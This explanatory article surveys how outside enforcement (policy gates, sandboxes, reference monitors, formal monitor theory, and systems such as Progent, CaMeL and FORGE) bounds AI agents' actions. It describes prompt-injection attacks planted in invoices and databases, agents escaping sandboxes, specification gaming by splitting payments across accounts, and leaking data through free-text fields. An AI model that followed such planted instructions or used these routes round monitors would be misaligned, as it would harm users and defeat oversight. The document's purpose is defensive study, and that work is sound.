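# How reliably hardware limits and policy enforcement bound what AI agents do

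## What does it mean to bound an agent's actions from outside?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions through software or machines. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides what to do with it, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have sent an email, deleted a file or moved money. Operators, the people and firms that run agents, therefore try to confine them. They shape the model itself through training or written instructions. They also place limits around the model that are meant to hold whatever it produces, such as a rule check before each action, a restricted environment for the agent's code or a physical stop on a machine. Operators cannot assume these outside limits will hold, since agents have escaped from several environments built to contain them, as *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

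### From model output to an effect in the world

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) uses the example of an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, one that sends email and one that transfers money. The assistant must follow three rules. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. It must not transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day. Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further. A program can check the transfer and revocation rules exactly, using records. The rule about personal data is harder to check because someone or something has to judge what a text contains.

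Suppose the user asks this assistant to pay a supplier's invoice and confirm by email. The model inside the assistant can only request these actions. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own". To request the payment, it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, in this case the transfer tool, an account and an amount. A separate program, the harness, reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then runs again and may request the email.

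Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe one turn of this loop in a harness they built. The harness first assembles the model's input from the user's request, standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant stored memory. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls. The harness discards malformed calls and checks each of the others against the permissions in force, then allows it, denies it or asks a person. It runs the approved calls, removes sensitive material from the results and adds them to the model's input. If a call is refused, the harness instead adds a message that the call did not go through, so the model can try something else on the next turn.

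An agent's action need not happen on the machine that runs the loop. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI hosts the harness, while the agent's commands run in an environment that could be a remote sandbox or the user's own laptop. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes tools that run in the operator's application from those that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. To stop an action before it takes effect, an operator has to know where it will happen.

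Tools also vary widely in how much they let an agent do. The transfer tool does one thing, while a tool that runs operating-system commands lets the agent start almost any program on the machine, and that program can keep acting without further tool calls.

### How enforcement differs from training and instruction

An outside limit acts between a model's request and its execution, so it determines which requests take effect. Training and instructions change which requests the model is likely to make. Abdollahi and colleagues grant that training and similar defences inside the model reduce risk, but they write that such defences "do not offer deterministic guarantees". A model that refrains from making a harmful request in nearly every test may still make it later, and nobody can predict when.

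Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. A user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document, which contains a line telling the agent to send internal data to a stranger's address. This is prompt injection, in which text in the material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. An operator can instruct the agent never to reveal confidential information, but the model still decides which instruction to follow. Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor that treats the agent as an untrusted source of requests that may attempt anything. The monitor checks where the email is going and which earlier material could have influenced it. It blocks an external message whose history includes both untrusted input and sensitive data, whatever the model's reason for sending it.

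Designers disagree about how hostile an agent they should plan for. Jin and colleagues assume an unreliable agent that may misread a rule or follow a planted instruction but is not an adversary, and they trust the operating system beneath their harness. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has already broken out of its sandbox and controls the operating system of its virtual machine. Both designs compare a single tool call with the rules in much the same way, but the choice of assumption matters a lot for where the check should run, because a capable and determined agent might go looking for the program that checks it, while a confused one is unlikely to.

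Outside limits require trust in the trusted computing base rather than in the model. This base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a limit to hold. In Palumbo and colleagues' design, it consists of the code that intercepts actions, the code that records how events depend on one another, and the monitor. In Airlock, it includes the processor, its firmware, and a second virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel and policy engines. Both designs enforce a policy, the set of rules saying which actions are allowed, and neither stops an unsafe action that the policy permits.

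### Rule checks, isolation and physical limits

A rule check works on individual actions. It is usually a gate, which runs before an action takes effect and can allow, block or replace it. Because the gate receives the tool call with its arguments, it can distinguish a payment of 50 from a payment of 5,000, or an approved recipient from an unknown one. It cannot control anything that does not pass through it.

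Isolation restricts an agent's environment by running its code in a sandbox, which is cut off from some or all of the outside world. The lighter version is a container, which isolates programs while they share the host machine's operating-system kernel. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware, and some designs also rely on the processor to keep the agent's memory separate from that of the components guarding it. Isolation covers everything the code does, including actions nobody thought to write a rule for, but it is blunt. A sandbox that forbids all external email prevents the leak in the vendor example, but it also prevents the assistant from confirming a payment. Palumbo and colleagues criticize sandboxing in general for this bluntness.

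Physical limits apply where an agent controls machinery. An interlock can keep a robot arm without power while its guard door is open, whatever command the software sends. Control engineers use a related arrangement called runtime assurance, which *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) cites as a precedent for agents. The paper describes an assured decision component that sits between a controller nobody fully trusts and the system that needs protection. Ray's assistant moves no machinery, so these limits hardly apply to it. For an agent that runs a pump or a laboratory robot, they may be the last safeguard against a bad command injuring someone.

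In practice, rule checks and isolation depend on each other. In Airlock, the virtual machine that holds the agent has only two routes to the outside, one for network traffic and one for files, and both lead into a second virtual machine that runs the rule checks. Without this isolation, the agent might find a way around the checks. The checks, in turn, let the operator do more than open or close each route.

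### Tying the decision to the action

To bound an agent's actions, a system has to hold each action until a decision arrives. A monitor that only logs a bad payment or raises an alarm about it doesn't limit the agent. The enforcement point is where the system holds the action, and the policy engine is the component that evaluates the policy for that action and returns allow, deny or ask a person. Policy and execution are tightly coupled when the component that decides also controls whether the action can happen. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer of this sort, lets an action execute if and only if the verdict is "permit". A verdict of "defer" also prevents execution, suspending the action until a person approves it or some other signal arrives.

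One program can still decide whether an action is allowed while others enforce the decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts every decision in one place and leaves firewalls, identity systems and similar systems only to enforce it. It argues that when separate systems decide, each has only part of the context, so an action can pass every check and still exceed what the agent is allowed to do. With Ray's assistant, the firewall would detect a connection to the usual mail server and the identity system would detect a valid login, but neither would detect the customer's date of birth in the message.

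In *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, Fernandez (2026) calls for a tighter coupling than this. Let *s* be the system's state when the policy engine evaluates an action, and *s\** its state when the action runs. The engine has established that the action is admissible in *s*, but the operator needs it to be admissible in *s\**. Suppose the daily cap is 1,000 and two copies of the assistant each request a transfer of 600 to the same recipient. If the engine reads the day's total before either payment has gone through, it will find zero both times and allow both, and the recipient will get 1,200.

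Fernandez proves that if other activity can always occur between evaluation and execution, no policy can guarantee that actions are admissible when they run. The proof follows quickly from its worst-case assumptions, and it is probably most useful for identifying that gap as the source of the problem. The remedy is to make the decision and the change one indivisible step, for instance by locking the day's total until the payment is complete. This is easy when the operator keeps the total and harder when a bank holds the relevant facts. Human approval has the same weakness, and the gap is longer because people are slow. If someone approves a payment at nine and it runs at noon, the system has to check it again at noon.

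### What the 1970s already worked out

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass the data to the program's owner. Even if denied access to other files, the program might leave data in a temporary file for its owner to collect, encode it in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the computer so that another program could read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are not meant to carry information.

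Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical", since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak. The fallback requires that anything the confined program calls be trusted or itself confined, and that the customer determine what goes into the remaining channels. Where full enforcement is too demanding, the customer can settle for a bound on the leak. For example, a bill in a suitably restricted form carries only a few bits or tens of bits.

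Agents make this problem worse, because their usefulness depends on legitimate channels. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines complete isolation as a separation into compartments between which no information or control can flow. Isolating Ray's assistant this way would make it safe but useless. Lampson also set aside the danger that a program might do its job wrongly, partly because the customer would have the bad output as evidence, but that evidence is little help when the output is a completed bank transfer.

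A reference monitor is a mechanism that compares every access a program attempts with a list of authorised ones. Anderson's three criteria (1972) are the standard for deciding whether to trust one. It must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise it may have a gap that nobody has found.

Current gates do not always meet Anderson's criteria. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) assess their own gate against these criteria and claim only partial success on tampering. The gate runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that can run commands there could disable it. The gate's signed log is useful because it would reveal later edits, but it would not stop the agent's next action.

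Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement that the monitor always run into a design principle called complete mediation, under which the system must check every access to every object for authority. They extended it to start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are tempted to suspend the checks, and they were skeptical of any scheme that saves time by reusing an earlier result. Under Ray's third rule, for example, a revocation at midday would have no effect if the harness relied on a permission check from that morning. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee explicitly depends on complete mediation and on the policy receiving accurate facts.

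Their other relevant principle is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the powers the job requires. This limits the damage when a check fails. An assistant that only has to sort the inbox should have no transfer tool, so that a mistake in the daily-cap rule can't cost the user money.

### Where a well-built limit can still fail

A gate can meet all of Anderson's criteria and still fail to do what its operator wanted. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built or tested for and those in which it is used. Suppose the check for personal data is a judge, a learned classifier that estimates whether a proposed action breaks a rule, and that its developers tuned it on English-language email. The user's firm then opens an office abroad, and messages start to include national identity numbers in a format that was absent from the tuning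 data. The error rates its developers measured may no longer apply, even though no one has attacked the system. Ray's statistical guarantee for judges assumes that the violations used for calibration resemble those that occur in deployment.

Specification gaming means meeting the stated objective or rule in a way that defeats its purpose. When it happens in training, researchers call it reward hacking. Suppose the assistant has to pay a supplier 3,000 against a daily cap of 1,000 per recipient, and the supplier has three bank accounts. If the policy counts each account as a recipient, the assistant can pay 1,000 into each account on the same day without violating the policy. The user presumably wanted to cap how much one party could receive in a day, but the policy only caps how much each account can receive.

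Unexpected tool use means using a tool for something its designers did not anticipate. For example, bank transfers usually carry a short reference line meant for an invoice number. If the assistant writes a customer's date of birth there, personal data reaches an unapproved recipient, and a gate that checks only emails for personal data misses it. Like Lampson's bill, the reference line has a legitimate purpose but can also carry a little extra information. The operator can extend the check to the reference line, but then needs to find out which other fields accept free text.

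## Which rules can an outside check enforce?

A gate decides whether to allow an action based only on what has happened so far, and it cannot take back anything it has already let through. Because of these two limits, even a gate that no agent can tamper with or avoid cannot enforce some rules. In the 2000s, researchers largely worked out which rules a gate can enforce on ordinary programs. Ray's 2026 paper adapts that work to agents, whose payments and emails nobody can recall.

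### Traces, bad prefixes and safety properties

A trace is the sequence of actions that take effect during a run. If Ray's assistant pays an invoice and then emails the supplier to confirm, the trace is *pay, confirm*. Blocked actions do not appear in it, because they change nothing outside the system. A trace may be infinite, since an assistant may run with no scheduled end.

A policy divides traces into those that comply and those that don't. A bad prefix is a finite opening stretch of a trace that no continuation can make compliant. If the rule is that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access, *revoke, send* is a bad prefix, because nothing the assistant does later changes the fact that it sent the email.

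A safety property is a policy whose every violation contains a bad prefix. Ray treats a policy *P* as a set of infinite traces, the ones that comply. *P* is a safety property if

∀*x* ∉ *P* ∃*n* ∀*y*: *x*[1..*n*]*y* ∉ *P*,

where *x*[1..*n*] is the first *n* actions of the trace *x* and *y* is any continuation. In words, every forbidden trace goes irreparably wrong at some definite step.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property, not a safety property, because any finite beginning of a trace can still be extended into one that complies. If the assistant has paid a supplier and sent no confirmation for a month, it may still send one tomorrow. Many practical rules combine the two kinds of property. A requirement to confirm every payment and never exceed a cap has a safety part, the cap, and a liveness part, the confirmation.

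### What a monitor can do by stopping a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and end the run when the next step would violate the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor observes only one run, so the policy must be checkable on each run without reference to other possible runs. The monitor also observes only the steps taken so far. If those steps break the policy, it must reject the run even if a later step could repair the violation, because the program might stop before that step. Finally, the monitor must reject a forbidden run after finitely many steps, because otherwise it never rejects it. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

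Schneider described the monitors as automata, machines that change state in response to the program's actions. One example enforces the rule that a program sends no messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits every action. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a second state that has no transition for sending, so any later attempt to send ends the run. The automaton doesn't have to store which file the program read, or when.

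An operator can run several of these monitors at once and enforce all of their policies, so adding a revocation rule to a spending cap requires no redesign of the cap. An operator can also replace a policy with a stricter one, which forbids some runs that the original permitted. At the extreme, a monitor that forbids every action enforces any safety property that permits inaction, but it also prevents the agent from doing anything useful.

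In Schneider's electronic commerce example, once a customer has paid, the automaton prohibits the seller from doing anything except providing the service. The seller can comply by doing nothing, so this safety property doesn't guarantee that the customer receives the service. That would take a liveness property, which a monitor can't enforce if it can only stop actions.

### Holding actions back

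*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes more powerful monitors, which can suppress an action without ending the run and insert actions of their own. Under the paper's definition, an effective monitor must be both sound and transparent. Soundness means that the monitor's output always complies with the policy. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that would have complied anyway. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could trivially enforce a rule against unconfirmed payments by blocking every payment.

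Given these requirements, Ray shows why a gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed". When the assistant proposes its first payment, the gate has to decide at once, based only on the actions so far. If it blocks the payment, it stops the complying run *pay, confirm*, which it was supposed to leave alone. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever follows, the money has gone and the rule is broken.

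An edit automaton avoids the dilemma by simulating the payment. It reports to the program that the payment went through, but holds it in a buffer and releases it only after the program issues the confirmation. *Edit Automata* gives the example of a market where customers take apples and pay for them. When a customer takes *n* apples, the monitor holds that action. If payment for *n* apples follows immediately, the monitor releases both actions together. If the customer does anything else, it issues a warning and abandons the transaction. Databases use the same idea when they collect the changes in a transaction and write either all of them at the end or none.

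Which policies edit automata can enforce also depends on whether runs can be infinite. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the analysis to programs that never end. It shows that edit automata can enforce renewal properties, provided that a program can decide whether a finite run complies and that doing nothing complies. Under a renewal property, an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. On a compliant run, the monitor therefore keeps reaching points where it can safely release the actions it has held back. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so is "every payment is eventually confirmed" if one confirmation can cover all earlier payments.

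Suppose, though, that every invoice needs its own confirmation, and that the assistant always starts the next payment before confirming the previous one. The assistant eventually confirms every payment, so the infinite run complies. But some payment is always unconfirmed, so the monitor can never release the actions it is holding. Ligatti and colleagues make this argument about programs that open and close resources, and it also applies to a monitor that has to reproduce the assistant's actions in their original order.

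Agents face a more basic obstacle. A monitor can simulate an action only if nothing outside its control has to respond. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of sending an email, which a monitor cannot simulate because the program may need the reply before it continues. Agents usually need the response too, since the result of each tool call shapes the next request. For example, if a confirmation email has to include the bank's reference number for a payment, a monitor can't hold the payment until the email is ready, because the assistant needs that number to finish the email.

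*Edit Automata* also covers the case where the program may issue actions in any order and the monitor must forward each action of a run that complies with the policy before considering the next. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can insert and suppress actions. This model seems right for most agents with irreversible tools.

An operator who needs confirmations can still get them by changing the system around the gate. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can enforce more when the program's possible runs are already restricted, for example because a tool has edited every program to close its files before it exits. Similarly, the operator could build the transfer tool to send the confirmation itself once the bank accepts the payment. The rule would then depend on the tool working, not on the model remembering to send the confirmation.

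### The exact boundary for a gate

Ray's gate sits between an agent and irreversible actions. It decides whether to allow a proposed action based on that action, the actions that have already taken effect, and the answers to a fixed list of yes/no questions, such as "Is this recipient on the approved list?" For now, we assume the answers are always correct.

Let Good(*P*) be the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix of *P*. Let Π be the list of questions and 𝒯 the kinds of test the gate can make on its data, such as comparing an amount with a constant. RA[𝒯; Π] stands for everything that a certain kind of automaton can recognise with those tests and questions. The automaton has a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers for data such as a user's name, and counters, including a separate one for each recipient if necessary. Ray proves that for any non-empty policy *P*,

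a gate of this kind can enforce *P* ⇔ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[𝒯; Π].

Enforcement here means both soundness and transparency. *P* must be non-empty because even inaction would break a policy that nothing satisfies, so no gate could enforce it.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. If an automaton can recognise the good prefixes, the gate runs that automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly those actions that would take it into a bad state. For the other direction, suppose *P* is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite trace whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of a complying trace. At every step, the history so far might belong to a complying trace, so transparency requires the gate to allow the next action, and it ends up allowing the entire forbidden trace. Ray shows that letting the gate randomise its decisions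 or substitute actions doesn't help.

The result assumes nothing about the agent, so the guarantee covers every possible sequence of proposed actions, including those from an agent that adapts after each refusal and tries again. If an outside check can enforce a rule, a more capable model is therefore no better able to break that rule as written.

The daily cap is inside it. For each recipient *k* and day *w*, the gate keeps a running total *s* of the transfers that went through. When the assistant proposes a transfer of *v*, the gate allows it if *s* + *v* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the cap, and then adds *v* to the total. With a cap of 500 and four proposed transfers to one recipient on the same day, it works like this:

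| Proposed transfer | Total if allowed | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | allow | 200 |
| 250 | 450 | allow | 450 |
| 100 | 550 | block | 450 |
| 50 | 500 | allow | 500 |

The sequence 200, 250, 100 is a bad prefix because it exceeds the daily limit of 500 and no later transfer can reduce what the recipient has received. Blocking the third transfer keeps the total at 450, so the fourth transfer, of 50, brings it exactly to the limit. A monitor of Schneider's original type would have ended the run at the third transfer, so the final 50 would never have been sent. The next day, the gate starts a new counter at zero instead of resetting the old one.

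The gate keeps the total within the cap but doesn't select the payments that would make the best use of it. If the assistant had proposed the 100 before the 250, the gate would have allowed the 200 and the 100, blocked the 250 and allowed the 50, for a total of 350. Substitution could help, for instance by replacing the blocked 250 with the 200 that still fits, if a part payment is useful to the supplier. In Ray's analysis, such replacements can make a gate less disruptive without widening the set of enforceable rules. Asking a person can have the same effect, but only if the person always chooses an action that keeps the trace good, and Ray proves nothing about people who make mistakes.

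### Actions a gate can see but not prevent

A monitor can observe some events that it cannot prevent. Schneider already knew that no monitor can enforce the rule that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, even though this rule is a safety property. A violation occurs at a definite moment, as a safety property requires, but it occurs because time passes, and the monitor cannot prevent that by stopping the program.

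*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) divides actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe. It compares two rules about time. One forbids any login for three time units after a failure, and the other requires a delivery within three time units of each request, unless the system stops in the meantime. Both are safety properties in the ordinary sense, but a monitor can enforce only the login rule. After a failure, it counts clock ticks and refuses logins until enough have passed. Under the delivery rule, a request followed by three ticks without a delivery still complies, because the delivery may come before the next tick. A fourth tick would break the rule, and the monitor can't prevent it because clock ticks are among the actions it can only observe.

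Basin and colleagues therefore strengthen the definition of safety. Roughly, every violation must become irreparable after a finite sequence of events, and the last of those events must be an action the gate can prevent. An operator can test a rule by asking which event completes the violation and whether the gate can block it. Ray's revocation rule passes. The gate can't and shouldn't prevent the user from revoking access, but it can block the email that follows, which is the forbidden event. A rule that the assistant must answer every complaint within an hour fails, because the hour runs out whether or not the model has produced an answer. For such a rule, a gate can at best raise an alarm.

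Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce the waiting rule if the wait is counted in the program's own steps instead of seconds, because the monitor can withhold the next step. This may be of limited use. If an assistant has to answer within ten actions and the monitor stops it after nine, it has broken no rule, but the customer still has no answer.

### Secrets and sets of runs

An outside check also can't enforce the rule "no secret leaks", but for a different reason. Suppose a user gives the assistant a confidential ceiling for a purchase. A supplier offers 3,000 and the assistant replies "accepted". If the assistant would have refused under any ceiling below 3,000, the supplier can infer from the reply that the ceiling is at least 3,000. If it would have accepted under any ceiling, the reply reveals nothing. The trace is identical in both cases, because they differ only in how the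 assistant would have behaved in runs that never took place, which a gate can't observe.

Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such policies a general form. A property is a set of traces, so one can test each trace on its own. A hyperproperty is a set of properties, so one has to test the whole set of traces a system could produce. Secure information flow is a hyperproperty that cannot be expressed as a property. Clarkson and Schneider also extended safety and liveness to hyperproperties and showed that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

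Blocking can even make a leak worse. Removing possible runs never violates a safety property, but Schneider observed that it can violate an information-flow policy. If all combinations of secret and message are possible, the message carries no information about the secret. If a check removes some combinations, the message may reveal something about the secret. For example, if a gate stops the word "accepted" whenever the offer exceeds the ceiling, the supplier could learn as much about the ceiling from silence as from a reply.

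Gates that aim to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule. The rule against sending after reading a file is a safety property, and if it covers every outgoing channel, the file's contents cannot leave in a message. The monitor of Palumbo and colleagues makes a finer distinction, based on what could have influenced each message. Rules like these also stop messages that would have revealed nothing, because they decide from a single run.

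Ray's rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is easier to enforce than "no secret leaks", because it concerns what each email contains. A gate can enforce the rule exactly if it can correctly determine whether an email contains personal data. The rule still allows an email that contains no personal data but lets the recipient infer some.

### Can anyone check the rules in advance?

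A mistyped rule might block a transfer only when the day's total is both above 500 and below 400, so it would never block anything. In a large rule set, the contradiction may be spread over many rules and long sequences of actions. A program that detects rules that can never fire would help operators find them before relying on them.

Ray proves that for sufficiently expressive rule languages, no program can always tell whether a rule set will ever fire. A language is expressive enough if it has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. The proof uses the two-counter machine, a simple imaginary computer with a short program and two such counters. Ray turns any such machine into a rule set that performs one step of the machine's program each time the agent acts. The rule set reaches its forbidden state, and so fires, exactly when the machine halts. A program that could always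 tell whether a rule set ever fires could therefore also tell whether any two-counter machine ever halts, which computer scientists have long known no general method can do.

A gate can still enforce the rules, because at each action it only has to work out the next step, which is quick. The impossibility applies to predictions about all future runs, so an operator may have a gate that enforces a rule set perfectly and still be unable to determine whether the rule set has any effect.

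Restricting the language avoids the problem. In the fragment Ray identifies, counters only increase, and each test compares one counter, possibly with the proposed amount added, with a fixed number. A recipient's counters change only when an action names that recipient. The fragment also allows a fixed set of global counters, as well as rules that store and compare identities, such as "only the user who logged in may open the file". Rules of different types must not depend on one another's internal state.

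Within these limits, deciding whether a rule set can ever fire is in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though possibly in a very long time. Two simplifications make this possible. First, once a total has passed the cap, its exact value no longer matters, so for a cap of 500 in whole units the analysis has to distinguish only the values from 0 to 500 and "more than 500". Second, recipients' totals do not affect one another, so if any recipient can trigger the rule, a run with a single recipient can trigger it too. The analysis therefore has to track only one recipient, even if the real gate tracks thousands.

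The fragment covers the daily cap, the revocation rule, and most quotas and rate limits, but it is easy to write a rule that falls outside it by accident. A cap on net spending, where refunds reduce the total, needs a counter that goes down, so Ray's result does not apply to it, though the question may still be decidable. Comparing two counters is a less obvious danger, because their difference can rise and fall even when each counter only rises. This restores the power that the restriction was meant to remove.

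Basin and colleagues found a similar divide when they studied whether a monitor can enforce a given policy at all. For policies written as regular languages, which a machine with finitely many states can recognise, the question is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For context-free languages, which allow nesting to any depth, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it for every policy. Both results are reasons to prefer simple rule languages for agents, even where a richer one would be more convenient.

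### What the theory takes for granted

All these results assume, as Anderson's criteria require, that every relevant action reaches the check and that the agent cannot tamper with the check. Schneider's rule about files and messages depends on the definitions of "read" and "send". A program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and the automaton protects only against those its author included. Whether an agent's actions reach the check depends on how engineers build the system, so a theorem about policies cannot establish it.

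The results also assume that the gate receives reliable information. To enforce the cap, it needs an accurate record of past transfers and a clock that the agent does not control, because an agent that could supply its own date could start a new allowance at any time. To enforce the rule about personal data, the gate in practice relies on a judge, which is sometimes wrong. If the judge fails to flag a message full of customers' dates of birth, a gate that implements Ray's construction perfectly will still let it through.

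## How does a policy engine decide whether a tool call may run?

The theory in the previous section assumed that the policy engine had correct rules and true facts. In practice, someone has to write the rules, and a program has to collect the facts just before the call runs. The main designs differ mostly in which facts they collect.

Suppose the user tells Ray's assistant, "Pay this month's invoice from the cleaning firm. It's in my inbox." The email contains a genuine invoice for 300 and hidden text in which an attacker tells the assistant to transfer 900 to a stranger's account. The model requests both transfers. The engine should allow the payment to the cleaning firm and refuse the transfer to the stranger.

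### One decision from request to log

The system must intercept a tool call before a policy engine can decide whether it may run. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a service that enforces policy in a gateway between agents and their tools. FORGE, a monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues, instead attaches to the functions in the agent's software that send tool calls and web requests.

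The engine then needs facts about the call, starting with the tool name and arguments, here the transfer tool, an account and an amount. FORGE adds the identity of the person the agent acts for, which the engine verifies from credentials, and a record of earlier events that may have influenced the call. FORGE delays its decision until that record is up to date, because otherwise it might decide on the transfer before the record shows that the agent had read the email.

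Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for connecting policy engines to agents, gives the engine similar information, including the call's arguments, the tool's security labels, any classifier results and a snapshot of the session. Each check is independent, so the engine has information about an earlier call only if the program running the agent includes it in the snapshot.

Next the engine evaluates the rules, which may conflict. AWS describes the usual approach in its account of Cedar, Amazon's policy language, which denies a request if no rule matches it or if any "forbid" rule matches, even when a "permit" rule also matches. FORGE likewise lets a denial override a permission, but the operator chooses what happens when no rule applies. This choice matters because people forget to write rules. If the default is to deny, a missing rule stops useful work and somebody complains,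 but if it is to allow, the gap may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

The enforcement point then applies the verdict. In Microsoft's specification, a verdict can allow the call, deny it, warn, or escalate to a person. The specification also fails closed, so an error in the policy or the evidence does not let the call through.

Finally, the system logs the decision. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit records every attempted call, verdict and outcome. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected.

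### Progent: rules on tool names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) bases the decision on the call alone and doesn't use a language model to make it. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of recipients or a text pattern. Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool first, then the allow rules, and blocks the call if none applies.

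The right rules depend on the task, though. A transfer is proper when the user asked for a payment but suspicious if they only asked for a summary. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each request, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent works. It first decides, without looking at a tool call's result, whether the call could justify a change. It reads the result and drafts a new policy only if the answer is yes.

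That draft may reflect a planted instruction, so Progent compares it with the policy in force. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

that is, if it allows nothing that *P* did not. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions on numbers and text can all hold at once, makes the comparison by looking for a call that *P′* allows and *P* blocks. Swapping one permitted account for another counts as an expansion, since it permits a transfer that was previously impossible. Between approvals the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

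The user mentioned only an invoice in the inbox, so the initial policy can allow the assistant to read the email but can't specify which account a transfer may go to. Once the assistant has read the email, the genuine transfer and the planted one both require an expansion of the policy, and the approver has to work out which account number belongs to the cleaning firm. If the user had typed that number, the initial policy could have included it, and the planted transfer would have matched no rule.

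According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Progent's policy updates may loosen the limits when a tool's result contains hostile text. The solver stops this from happening without the user's approval, but it can't stop the user from approving the wrong change. However, only 6% of policy updates in one set of tests needed approval, so a user might read the requests.

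### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot rewrite

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, settles the order of actions before the agent reads any outside text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it splits the work between two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the task. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no access to the tools. For the cleaning invoice, the program might run as follows:

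1. Fetch the latest email from the cleaning firm.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount.
3. Transfer that amount to that account.

An interpreter runs the program and stores the email as a variable whose contents the planning model never receives. The program contains one transfer, so the hidden text can't add another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on trusted information. Outside text can still select among the branches in the plan. If the program pays a late fee whenever the invoice is overdue, whoever writes the email can trigger the fee by claiming the invoice is overdue.

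The attacker could also use the hidden text to make the quarantined model return the stranger's account number in step 2, which would send the program's only transfer to the stranger. To prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from and attaches that record to anything computed from that value. A policy can then require that the account number for a transfer come from the user or a trusted address book. Under that policy, CaMeL would refuse the transfer because the account number came from the email. Without it, CaMeL would pay the stranger even though the plan was never altered.

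CaMeL's protection also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL: an orchestrator that delegates work, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends messages. They planted an instruction in the database. The orchestrator handled the database's contents as untrusted data, but it included a summary of them in its request to the messaging agent without the "untrusted" label. The messaging agent therefore treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and added a step to its plan that emailed job applicants' details to an outside address.

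Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, any hierarchy of two or more such agents loses control-flow integrity if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data carries a record of its origin as it passes between agents.

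### FORGE: rules over a graph of influences

FORGE records which events could have influenced later ones, without changing how the agent works. It represents every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow to each later event that may depend on it. A model's output depends on everything in the conversation it received, so FORGE includes too many arrows rather than risk omitting one, which could hide an attack. The extra arrows may cause unnecessary refusals.

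The rules are in Datalog, a language from database research in which a program derives new facts from known ones until nothing more follows. It suits this job because influence passes along chains of any length, and a rule can refer to itself. In simplified form, a policy for the invoice case might be:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input.
- An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event.
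- Deny a transfer if it is tainted and its destination is not anchored.

A destination is anchored if it appears in the user's request, in a record the operator maintains or in another trusted source. Both transfers are tainted, because the model had read the email before requesting either. The stranger's account isn't in any trusted source, so FORGE refuses the planted transfer. FORGE allows the genuine transfer if the operator's records contain the cleaning firm's account.

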